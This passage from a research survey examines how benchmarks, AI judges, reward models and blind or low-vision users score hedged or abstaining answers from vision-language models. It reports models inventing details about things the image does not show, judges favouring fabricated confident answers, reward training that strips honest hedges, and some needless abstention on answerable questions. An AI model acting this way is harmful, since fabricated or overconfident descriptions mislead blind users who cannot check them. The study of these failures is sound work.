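| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | IP-M3ID | 26.4 | 76% | 2.5 | 51.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Ordinary | 24.4 | 11% | −38.1 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | IP-M3ID | 17.1 | 57% | −34.0 | 35.7 |

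A developer who looked only at the answer score would choose the ordinary version of every model, although IP-M3ID does better on the other two scores each time. Kalai and colleagues describe the same conflict, which appears here with the kind of photograph that blind people send.

With IP-M3ID, Qwen3-VL abstained on 129 of the unanswerable questions but also on about 88 of the 346 answerable ones. Its effective reliability of 5.0 was the highest among the five models with detailed results, but it is barely better than the 0 a model would get for never answering.

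### Precision, recall and F1

F1 combines the precision and recall of a model's abstentions into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the 600 VizWiz-LF questions, Huh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.73 for GPT-4V without an abstention instruction and 0.71 with one. With the instruction, Gemini's F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.57 and LLaVA's from 0.24 to 0.72. The expert describers scored 0.62.

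A model that abstained on everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.38, since 38% of the questions count as unanswerable. Its F1 would be 0.55, more than double Gemini's result without the instruction and almost equal to its result with it, even though the model would have answered no questions. F1 ignores whether a model's answers are correct, so developers need to report answer accuracy too.

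### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

The Brier score is the squared difference between an answer's stated probability r and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The wrong answer "canned peaches" at 95% scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and the right answer "probably canned pears" at 60% scores 0.4², or 0.16.

Suppose an answer really has probability p of being right. The expected score for stating r is:

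p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on r. The rest reaches its minimum of 0 when r equals p, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. For an answer that is 55% likely to be right, stating 55% gives an expected score of 0.25, while stating 95% gives 0.41.

The squaring is essential. If the score were the absolute difference between r and the outcome, stating 55% would give an expected score of 0.495 and stating 100% would give 0.45, so the model would get a better (lower) score by exaggerating its confidence.

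A model can report its confidence accurately and still give a useless answer. If it names the wrong fruit with 0% confidence, its Brier score is perfect. Xiao and colleagues avoid this with a training reward that also gives a point for a correct answer. When the model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is correct, the expected reward is p², which favours the more likely answer.

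That reward still doesn't favour abstaining. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01 if the model states 10%, so an abstention scored 0 never does better. A benchmark that combines probabilities with abstentions needs a separate rule for scoring abstentions. If models express their confidence in words, it also needs a way to turn "probably" into a number.

### How automatic metrics treated long answers

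Before a benchmark can score a written reply, software must check whether the paragraph matches a reference such as "pears". Huh and colleagues compared four ways to do this on 360 long answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts. ROUGE and METEOR mainly count shared words, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of words. LAVE uses an AI model, here GPT-4, to compare the reply with the reference. The table shows how the long answers scored against the crowd's short answers.

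| Metric | GPT-4V | Gemini | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LAVE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The first three metrics rank Gemini first and GPT-4V last, and LAVE reverses the order. Length explains much of the difference. A simple word-overlap score is:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in reply + words in reference)

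If the reference answer is "pears", a correct 16-word reply (Gemini's average length) scores 0.12, and a correct 73-word reply (GPT-4V's average) scores 0.03. Every sentence that explains the blur or suggests a new photograph lowers the score. An admission such as "I can't read the label" can score zero, because it shares no words with the reference "unanswerable".

Huh and colleagues also scored only the sentences that gave an answer. ROUGE then rose to 0.19 for GPT-4V and 0.20 for the experts, close to Gemini's 0.22. This removes the penalty for explanations and warnings, but also any credit for them. With the experts' long answers as references, GPT-4V and Gemini both scored 0.22 on ROUGE, but GPT-4V still scored higher on LAVE, at 0.76 to Gemini's 0.45.

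Of the four, only LAVE produced scores that correlated moderately with human ratings. This is a good reason to prefer LAVE to word overlap for long replies, although GPT-4 may be biased towards answers from a closely related model.

### Tests built around unanswerable questions

Several benchmarks deliberately include questions that can't be answered from the image. As Fauzan and Surya describe them, UNK-VQA alters the image or the question, while TUBench uses images that lack the needed information. MM-UPD consists of multiple-choice problems in which the correct option is missing or in which the image or the options don't fit the question.

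MM-UPD pairs each unsolvable problem with a solvable version. Its main score, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model solves the solvable version and withholds an answer to the unsolvable one. A model that always answers or always abstains therefore scores 0.

Other ways of combining the same results can give much higher scores. For example, a model that solves 70% of the solvable problems and abstains on 50% of the unsolvable ones has a dual accuracy of 35% if the two results are independent. The harmonic mean of 70% and 50%, the kind of average F1 uses, is 58%.

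In *Dr. No* (November 2026), Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues used a harmonic mean to score the balance between answering and abstaining on UNK-VQA. They adjusted a few internal features of LLaVA-1.6 that they had linked to answering and abstaining, which improved the balance more than methods that reject low-confidence answers. On MM-UPD, the adjustment worked best when the image or the options didn't fit the question, and less well when the correct option was missing. This suggests that a single high score may not carry over to other reasons for abstaining.

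### Blurred and cropped images in MM-AQA

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built MM-AQA from 2,079 questions about college-level science and long documents. They made 942 of them unanswerable by damaging the image or document, or by changing the question. The benchmark separately reports accuracy on answerable questions, where abstaining counts as an error, and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

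The table gives the results for the science questions. Each cell shows the result with an ordinary prompt, then with an instruction that warned of consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% → 59.7% | 1.2% → 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% → 61.8% | 4.9% → 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% → 47.3% | 4.0% → 18.2% |

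The warning raised abstention sharply and reduced accuracy modestly. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that incentives matter. Even with the warning, all three models answered most of the unanswerable science questions. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

Abstention also varied with what was wrong with the question or image. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 78.5% of questions rewritten to be unanswerable, 43.3% of those with blurred, very dark or bar-covered images, and 26.2% of those with cropped or masked images. The last two groups contain only 60 and 80 questions, but their order matches Lan and colleagues' finding that models chose "unknown" more often for heavy noise than for missing content. A benchmark that tested only blur could therefore overstate how often a model will report that a label is outside the frame.

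For an overall score, Madhusudhan and colleagues use a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (R × A − E × N) / √((R + E) × (R + N) × (A + E) × (A + N))

R is the number of correct answers, A the number of correct abstentions, N the number of needless abstentions, and E the number of wrong answers, including every answer to an unanswerable question. The maximum score is 1. The best system averaged 0.34 over the two parts of the benchmark, against about 0.83 for human experts, which is an estimate based on other results.

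The software counts a reply as an abstention if it contains a phrase from a set list. It could therefore count "I don't know the brand, but this is a can of pears" as an abstention, even though the reply gives a useful answer. It could also count an abstention as an answer if the wording isn't on the list.

### Scoring the reason for a refusal

In *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge first determines whether a reply refuses to answer. Another then rates the reason for each refusal and the helpfulness of every reply, both from 1 to 10. A refusal with no reason gets at most 3 for its reasoning, and one with a clear reason that fits the image gets at least 7. "I can't tell, because the lettering is out of focus" would score well above "I can't answer that" for reasoning, a difference that recall and effective reliability do not measure.

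On average, the 28 models refused 21.3% of the 12,158 questions and scored 6.09 for their reasons and 6.99 for helpfulness. Llama 3.2 90B refused most often, at 55.3%, but scored lowest on both measures, so its refusal rate alone would be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. This selected for failures, so the average refusal rate doesn't estimate how often models refuse ordinary unanswerable questions. The questions also concern outside knowledge, false premises, matters of opinion and vague references, not illegible labels. Since every question is unanswerable, a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate.

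### Videos recorded by blind and low-vision people

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested models on material closer to everyday use. They wrote 882 questions and answers for 98 videos recorded by BLV people. Some questions are about an object's colour, shape or number, and others are about its position. A third group, the adversarial questions, is about things the video doesn't show, so the correct reply is that there isn't enough information.

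Seven open models scored between 56.0% and 78.2% on the descriptive questions but only 7.7% to 17.7% on the adversarial ones. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video didn't show this. LLaVA-Video had the best descriptive score and the worst adversarial score. Its overall result was within 0.1 points of the best, so an average over all questions would hide its poor adversarial score.

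Telling the models to express uncertainty when necessary had limited success. Some improved only slightly on the adversarial questions, and others also began to express uncertainty about questions the video could answer.

The same study translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL had the best average across languages, at 44.9%, compared with 61.9% for the original English questions. In one example, a question about a book's title was answered correctly in English ("dog years"), but the Greek version was declared unanswerable. The photograph was legible, so an abstention can reflect a model's weakness in the question's language rather than a poor picture.

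### Which methods give credit for a partial answer

Most of these methods cannot properly score a partial answer such as "This is a can of fruit, but I can't read which kind." Under the VizWiz accuracy rule, "can of fruit" earns 0.6 if two of the ten workers wrote the same words, and 0 if they all wrote "pears". In the second case, effective reliability would deduct the full penalty c even though the answer is true, just as it would for the wrong answer "peaches".

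LAVE's judge rates each answer from 1 to 3. Ambiguous or incomplete answers get a 2, which is worth half a point. Karamolegkou and colleagues use this scale with Llama 3.3 as the judge. MoHoBench's helpfulness rating can also give credit for relevant details in a reply that declines to answer the main question, but it doesn't separately measure which details are supported and which are missing.

In a food-recognition test, *Lost in Contrast* grades a hedged answer like any other, but marks a reply incorrect if it names several competing dishes. By the same rule, "peaches or pears" would score 0 even if one of the fruits is correct.

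Scoring each detail separately would avoid these problems. Suppose a correct detail gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and one that the reply marks as unreadable scores 0. "A can of fruit, kind unreadable" would score 1, and a wrong guess of "canned peaches" would score 1 − c. The product labels from Garg and colleagues' experiment contain most of the information such a score needs, although the experiment gave no credit for incomplete captions.

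## How AI judges, reward models and human raters treat hedged answers

Benchmarks score a finished model, but developers also use ratings to train one. In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same question and choose the better one. A second AI model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant's high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model gives lower scores to replies containing "probably", the assistant will learn to leave the word out, even when a photograph is too blurred to justify a plain statement.

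AI judges now do some of this rating, as well as much of the grading in benchmarks.

### How a slight preference can remove most hedges

A typical reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which reply people will choose:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Suppose raters compare "canned peaches" and "probably canned peaches" for many blurred photographs and choose the direct reply 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly will score the direct reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

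RLHF usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty and d is the direct reply's advantage in score, the ideal result of training is:

new odds of hedging = old odds × e^(−d/β)

With β at 0.1, an assistant that originally hedged half of these replies would hedge about 12% of them after training. The numbers are invented, and real training rarely reaches the ideal result, but a 55–45 preference could in principle remove three-quarters of the hedges. The loss would be just as large for blurred photographs as for sharp ones, unless the raters' preference depended on the picture.

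### Reward scores and raters' choices

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) investigated why language models use overconfident wording. It compared hedges with "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain it's", and with plain statements, which contain neither. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example instructions used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its original and chat versions. This suggests that RLHF causes the change, but the Llama chat models had been trained with both example instructions and RLHF, so the Llama comparison can't separate their effects.

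The researchers then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, with questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges. Given the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges, the formula above predicts that people would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. But the test used only the openings of replies, such as "I think it's", with no city after them, so the scores are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size in complete replies.

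People's actual choices were much closer to even. In four datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They didn't favour added certainty either, since strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

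Training on such choices would favour "These are canned peaches" over both "These are certainly canned peaches" and "These are probably canned peaches". The plain version can still mislead. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to trivia questions, and the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty.

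### Whether raters dislike hedges or errors

Raters may reject hedged answers because those answers are more often wrong. In the same study, nine language models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions correctly 53% of the time when the answer contained a strengthener and 32% when it contained a hedge.

Suppose a rater with no view on hedging compares pairs of such answers, chooses the correct one when only one is correct, and otherwise picks at random. If the two answers' errors are independent, this rater will choose the strengthened answer in about 60% of pairs and the hedged one in 40%. That gap is larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found in the preference data. The annotators' choices alone therefore don't prove that they disliked hedging, though this comparison doesn't prove they were unbiased, because the accuracy figures come from different questions.

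Raters don't always notice errors, however. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had relatively little weight in people's overall scores, so wording can have more influence. Admissions of ignorance have a further disadvantage because annotators often disagree about replies that decline a request citing the model's limited abilities, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). The standard release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated replies, leaves out examples with high disagreement, so it may contain fewer such replies for training reward models.

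### AI judges grading the same answer with and without a hedge

A fairer test keeps the answer the same and changes only the wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that does this. It starts with 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a strengthener and once with a hedge, using the expressions that Zhou and colleagues had found most often in models' replies. People checked the rewrites and corrected unnatural wording. Each AI judge then received the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and graded that version as correct or incorrect.

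The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers. People had marked 844 of these as correct and 156 as wrong.

| Judge | Correct, no marker | Correct, strengthener | Correct, hedge | Wrong, no marker | Wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
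| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

When answers were hedged, four of the five judges rejected more of them, whether right or wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo rejected slightly fewer. The smallest judge rejected over half of the correct hedged answers. The size of the effect also depended on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers fell by 19 points when GPT-4 wrote them, but by only 6.6 points when New Bing did.

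The judges had the reference answer, so a hedge gave them no useful information about correctness. But some of the inserted hedges were strong. One reply began, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and then gave a name. Under the rule that Huh and colleagues used for VizWiz-LF, that opening would make the whole reply an abstention, so a judge could reject it for reasons other than a dislike of caution.

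EMBER also contains 823 pairs of replies to instructions, one correct and one incorrect. Without any markers, GPT-4o chose the correct reply 93.3% of the time. That fell to 88.3% when only the correct reply had a hedge, and rose to 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. When both replies had a hedge, accuracy hardly changed.

When Llama 3 70B compared replies from two models, it preferred the stronger model's replies 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to those replies, this fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on such a judge could replace a better model with a worse one because the better model discloses its doubts.

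Human judges were almost unaffected by hedging. Nine people graded 100 of the factual answers, with three people grading each version. They matched the correct grade 87.3% of the time for answers with no marker or with a strengthener, and 87.0% of the time for hedged ones. This is compatible with the findings on preference data, because these people graded correctness against a reference answer, while preference raters choose the reply they like better, often without a reference. Giving raters the correct answer may remove much of the penalty for hedging.

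The penalty also appears when there is no single correct answer. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models grade job-interview answers that differed only in hedging. On a five-point scale, the hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. (The paper gives 25.6%, which matches the gap as a percentage of the hedged score.) A sample of the models' explanations cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the content was the same. Confidence may matter more in an interview than in a question about a label, so the effect may differ in size there.

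### Newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still penalise hedges. They compared "The answer is", followed by an answer, with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the same answer. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should score the four combinations in this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

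C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is an expression of uncertainty. For the can of pears, the order from best to worst would be "pears", "I think pears", "I think peaches" and "peaches". Under this ordering, needlessly hedging a correct answer can lower its score slightly, but hedging a wrong answer should raise its score.

All five reward models generally did the reverse with wrong answers, scoring the direct version higher. The one exception across the four sets of questions was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer also reduced how often the reward models ranked it above a direct wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

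The researchers then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They computed a direction p in the same way as in the *TRAPSBench* steering experiment, but from hedged and direct answers. Instead of adding it, they removed its contribution from each reply's hidden state h before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The table gives results before and after the correction. The middle columns cover MMLU, a set of exam questions, and the last column gives the average across all four sets.

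| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Accuracy lost to the hedge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
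| Skywork Llama 8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

DeBERTa, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested with bare openings, had the smallest hedging penalty of the five in complete answers. But its accuracy had little room to fall, because it ranked answers at about the level of chance even without hedges.

The correction nearly eliminated the average penalty, and the five models' average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. But it did not produce the ideal ordering. Even on questions where a reward model had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, its corrected version scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged one in about a quarter to nearly half of cases, depending on the model and the questions. An assistant trained with a corrected model might start hedging about labels it can read clearly.

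Stating confidence as a number or grade raises a similar problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured high stated confidence, and that language models were consistently overconfident after RLHF. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and corrected the reward models' scores. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correction roughly doubled the correlation between the preferred label and correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. At the same strength, it cut the correlation for Skywork Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13, so developers would have to adjust it for each model. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, so the effect on its replies is untested.

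### Hedges that deserve a lower score

A reward model that never penalised hedges would encourage an assistant to hedge everything. "This might be a can" is a poor description of a photograph that plainly shows a can. "I'm not entirely sure" is less useful than "The lettering is out of focus", because the user can't tell from it what is uncertain or what to do about it.

Whether a penalty for hedging is justified depends on what the judge is grading. In EMBER, the judge's task was to grade correctness, so an ideal judge would ignore hedges. A rater grading usefulness should consider them, and has good reason to prefer "pears" to "probably pears" when the label is legible. Studies that attach the same hedge to right and wrong answers can show a general dislike of hedging, but not whether raters would reward an assistant that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

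*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, includes instructions to rate whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness. A reply with minor errors can score well if it identifies precisely where it may be wrong, while vague doubt counts for less. Under these instructions, "This is a can of fruit, probably peaches, but I can't read the name" should score higher than an unhedged wrong answer, provided the rater can see that the name is unreadable.

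### Judges and rewards for questions about images

All experiments on hedging so far used text alone. No published study seems to have measured how multimodal judges, reward models or human raters score the same answer about a poor photograph with and without a hedge. Related work on images gives some reason to expect that hedged answers would score lower, but it mostly tests missing information or added explanations rather than hedging.

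*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest example. A user asks for a park's name, which the photograph doesn't show. One reply correctly avoids naming the park, and the other invents a name and says it is written on a bench. The AI judge chose the reply with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the user's question directly, correctly answered that the picture didn't show a name.

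Zou and colleagues compared how often AI judges agreed with people when people had preferred the more informative reply and when they had preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o's agreement was 59.0 percentage points lower in the second group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. After the researchers made the replies equally long, the gaps were still 44.6 and 33.7 points. A correct admission that a label is unreadable could therefore lose because it is less informative, even if the judge doesn't penalize the word "probably".

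Many judges also make little use of the picture. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) replaced the image with a black one and measured how much of the possible reduction in score each judge made. The figure was 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, 19% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for GPT-4.1 mini. At 19% of the possible reduction, a reply that had scored 9 out of 10 would still get about 7.5. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges can fail to penalise a reply that contradicts the image even when they can answer the question correctly themselves. A judge with this weakness can't reliably tell a justified hedge from an unnecessary one.

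Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested the effect of supporting text. When they added an ordinary explanation to wrong answers, 14 judges' average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7%. For correct answers it fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. They summarise a judge's readiness to reject with a criterion from signal detection theory:

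criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, and a higher criterion means that the judge rejects answers more readily. Explanations lowered the criterion by 0.39 on average. The same formula, applied to GPT-4o's grades for GPT-4's answers in EMBER, gives a criterion about 0.55 higher when a hedge is present. The two tests used different questions and judges, but together they suggest that judges could favor a confident guess with a plausible reason over an honest hedge, both because it includes an explanation and because it doesn't hedge.

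Explanations also had an effect when Cai and colleagues added noise to the pictures or compressed them heavily. On those pictures, explanations lowered the rate at which nine judges rejected wrong answers by 18 to 19 points, compared with 16 points on clean pictures. The researchers had first removed questions with low-quality images, so the test doesn't cover naturally blurred or badly framed photographs.

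### Rewarding an assistant for recognising weak evidence

Training experiments with images show that reward design can change how often a model declines to answer. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared two reward models trained on the same examples. One scored only a reply's outcome, while the other separately scored the description of the image and the judgement of whether that description was enough to support an answer. The second could therefore penalise a reply that correctly described capsules as unlabelled but then treated them as vitamins.

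The study used each reward model to train Qwen 3.5 2B, a small open model, and tested it on 931 ambiguous pictures paired with risky requests. A reply counted as correct only if it declined because the picture was ambiguous. The original model did so in 48.7% of cases, compared with 48.3% after training with outcome rewards and 61.6% after training with rewards for separate steps. For Gemma 4 E4B, outcome rewards lowered the rate from 59.0% to 55.4%, while step rewards raised it to 63.6%.

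Outcome training looked better under a second grading scheme, where it raised Qwen's abstention on ambiguous pictures from 21.8% to 72.5%, but also raised needless abstention on clear, safe ones from 0.3% to 11.7%. Step training did better on both, with 91.1% and 4.8%. The evidence that step training works better is therefore stronger than the evidence that outcome training has no effect. An AI judge graded all the replies, and Reddy and colleagues didn't check its grades against human ones. The ambiguity in their training pictures came mostly from what was shown, such as a device that could be a hobby project or a weapon, so the gains may not carry over to blurred labels.

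*PAVE* (2026) describes a reward designed for BLV users:

R = 2C + S/5

C is 1 if an AI evaluator considers the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and S rates the answer's quality for these users from 0 to 5. Every correct answer earns at least 2 points and every incorrect one at most 1, so "probably pears" scores higher than a fluent but incorrect "peaches" if the evaluator marks the hedged answer correct.

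The formula protects a partial answer only if the list of accepted answers includes it. If the evaluator marked "This is a can of fruit, but I can't read which kind" as incorrect and rated its quality 4, it would earn 0.8 points. A false answer of "canned peaches" rated 5 would earn 1 point, so training would favour it.

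## How blind and low-vision people read hedged descriptions

A hedge protects a blind or low-vision user only if it changes what the user believes or does. Researchers have measured this through stated preference (which description people say they would rather have), perceived plausibility (how likely they think a description is to be right), and error detection (whether they notice a false statement). A user may prefer replies that mention blur, but still find an unhedged wrong answer just as believable and never notice that a can described as peaches contains pears.

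### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures that Microsoft software had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but incomplete, and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, and explained that openings such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident the software was.

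The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some of her opponents might say the country's best days were behind it. The photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the tweet with the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the hedged caption described a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

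People's behaviour didn't always match what they said about their own caution. The participant who imagined the older skateboarder had rated her trust in captions at 50% and said she checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them. Yet she said she would probably have shared Clinton's tweet as a picture of a skateboarder. Another participant called the confidence statements the least useful part of the captions because he already knew a computer had written them.

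Six people are too few to show how common this is. Current models rarely make errors as obvious as mistaking a politician for a skateboarder, but their more believable errors leave readers with even fewer inconsistencies to explain away.

In interviews reported in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed themselves rather than the model for low-stakes errors, citing their camera angle or the lighting. Many couldn't tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction. An accurate message such as "The lettering is out of focus" would help them tell the difference. But if the photograph is sharp and the model has misread it, that message will lead them to retake the picture unnecessarily.

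### Stressing the chance of error

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Each person read ten tweets with captions. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four ways of stating the software's confidence. The table shows how each of the four began for a caption with very low confidence and for one with very high confidence.

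| Wording | Confidence of 5% | Confidence of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, as a number | "There's a 5% chance that's…" | "There's a 98% chance that's…" |
| Chance of error, as a number | "There's a 95% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" | "There's a 2% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
| Chance of being right, in words | "I'm only sort of confident that's…" | "I'm absolutely sure that's…" |
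| Chance of error, in words | "I have absolutely no idea, but my best guess is that it's…" | "There's no way I'm wrong about this. That's…" |

Four captions matched their tweets well, four matched badly, and two were in between. The next table compares wording that stressed the chance that a caption was right with wording that stressed the chance that it was wrong.

| Average rating | Chance of being right | Chance of error |
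|---|---|---|
| Trust in badly fitting captions (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Help from badly fitting captions in understanding the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Help from well-fitting captions in understanding the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

MacLeod and colleagues found that stressing the chance of error made people more sceptical of captions that seemed odd. It didn't significantly change their trust in the captioning system as a whole, which averaged 3.9 out of 5, so the researchers recommend stressing the chance of error. They found no significant difference between expressing uncertainty in numbers and in words.

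The effect on trust is small. The researchers ranked all the trust ratings for badly fitting captions from lowest to highest. The average rank was 214 with the first kind of wording and 191 with the second. From these ranks and the 400 ratings (four from each person), one can calculate how often a random rating from the first group would be higher than a random one from the second, counting ties as half:

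0.5 + (214 − 191) / 400 ≈ 0.56

If the wording had no effect, the result would be 0.5. The published effect size implies that the researchers treated the 400 ratings as independent, although ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The result is therefore less certain than its p-value of under 0.01 suggests.

The spoken-style versions differ in strength as well as emphasis. "I have absolutely no idea" is a much stronger warning than "I'm only sort of confident", though both stand for the same score. The numerical versions are a fairer comparison, but MacLeod and colleagues don't report the effect of emphasis for them separately. Every caption came with some statement of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a hedge is better than none.

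The bigger problem for product photographs is that people reacted to how well a caption fitted its context, not to whether it was true. One well-fitting caption, under a tweet about wildlife photographs, described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. Another reported broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto and basil. Stressing the chance of error did not lower trust in the well-fitting captions, and it made them seem slightly more helpful. "Canned peaches" fits a kitchen shelf as well as the bear fitted the wildlife tweet, so the same wording might do little to make a user doubt it.

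### Why a short, confident answer can seem reliable

Huh and colleagues had 20 blind or low-vision (BLV) people and 20 sighted people rate long answers that GPT-4V, Gemini and expert describers gave to VizWiz questions. They used only one answer per question so that raters couldn't compare different answers to the same question. Some sighted raters saw the photographs and judged whether the answers were correct. The BLV raters judged how likely the answers were to be correct, in some cases after hearing a short description of the photograph.

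Sighted raters who saw the photographs rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from GPT-4V and the experts. Blind and low-vision raters gave answers from all three sources high plausibility ratings, with an average of 0.84 out of 1. People who had only the text largely could not detect the false statements that lowered Gemini's scores among sighted raters.

Interviews with the BLV raters suggest that extensive detail made the longer answers from GPT-4V and the experts seem more correct, but expressions of doubt made them seem less so. These answers expressed doubt more often than Gemini's, usually because of poor image quality. Gemini gave little detail but rarely mentioned a problem, and raters trusted it despite its brevity. An assistant that discloses that a photograph is blurred can therefore seem less credible than one that doesn't mention the blur.

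This explanation rests on what raters said afterwards. The researchers didn't add or remove hedges from otherwise identical answers, and the three sources also differed in length, detail and accuracy. The ratings don't show that people believed Gemini more than the others, only that its errors and brevity did little to lower its ratings. The raters were judging other people's photographs and couldn't pick up the object to check.

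Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, found a similar reaction to tentative wording. They asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable parts of descriptions of difficult pictures. When participants had only one description of a picture, they flagged 24 claims in total, 13 for missing detail and five for tentative wording. One participant asked why a description used "appears to be" for a baseball card when it later named the team.

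The absence of hedging could also mislead participants. One considered the description of a bar chart of references to alcohol on Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it sounded factual and contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

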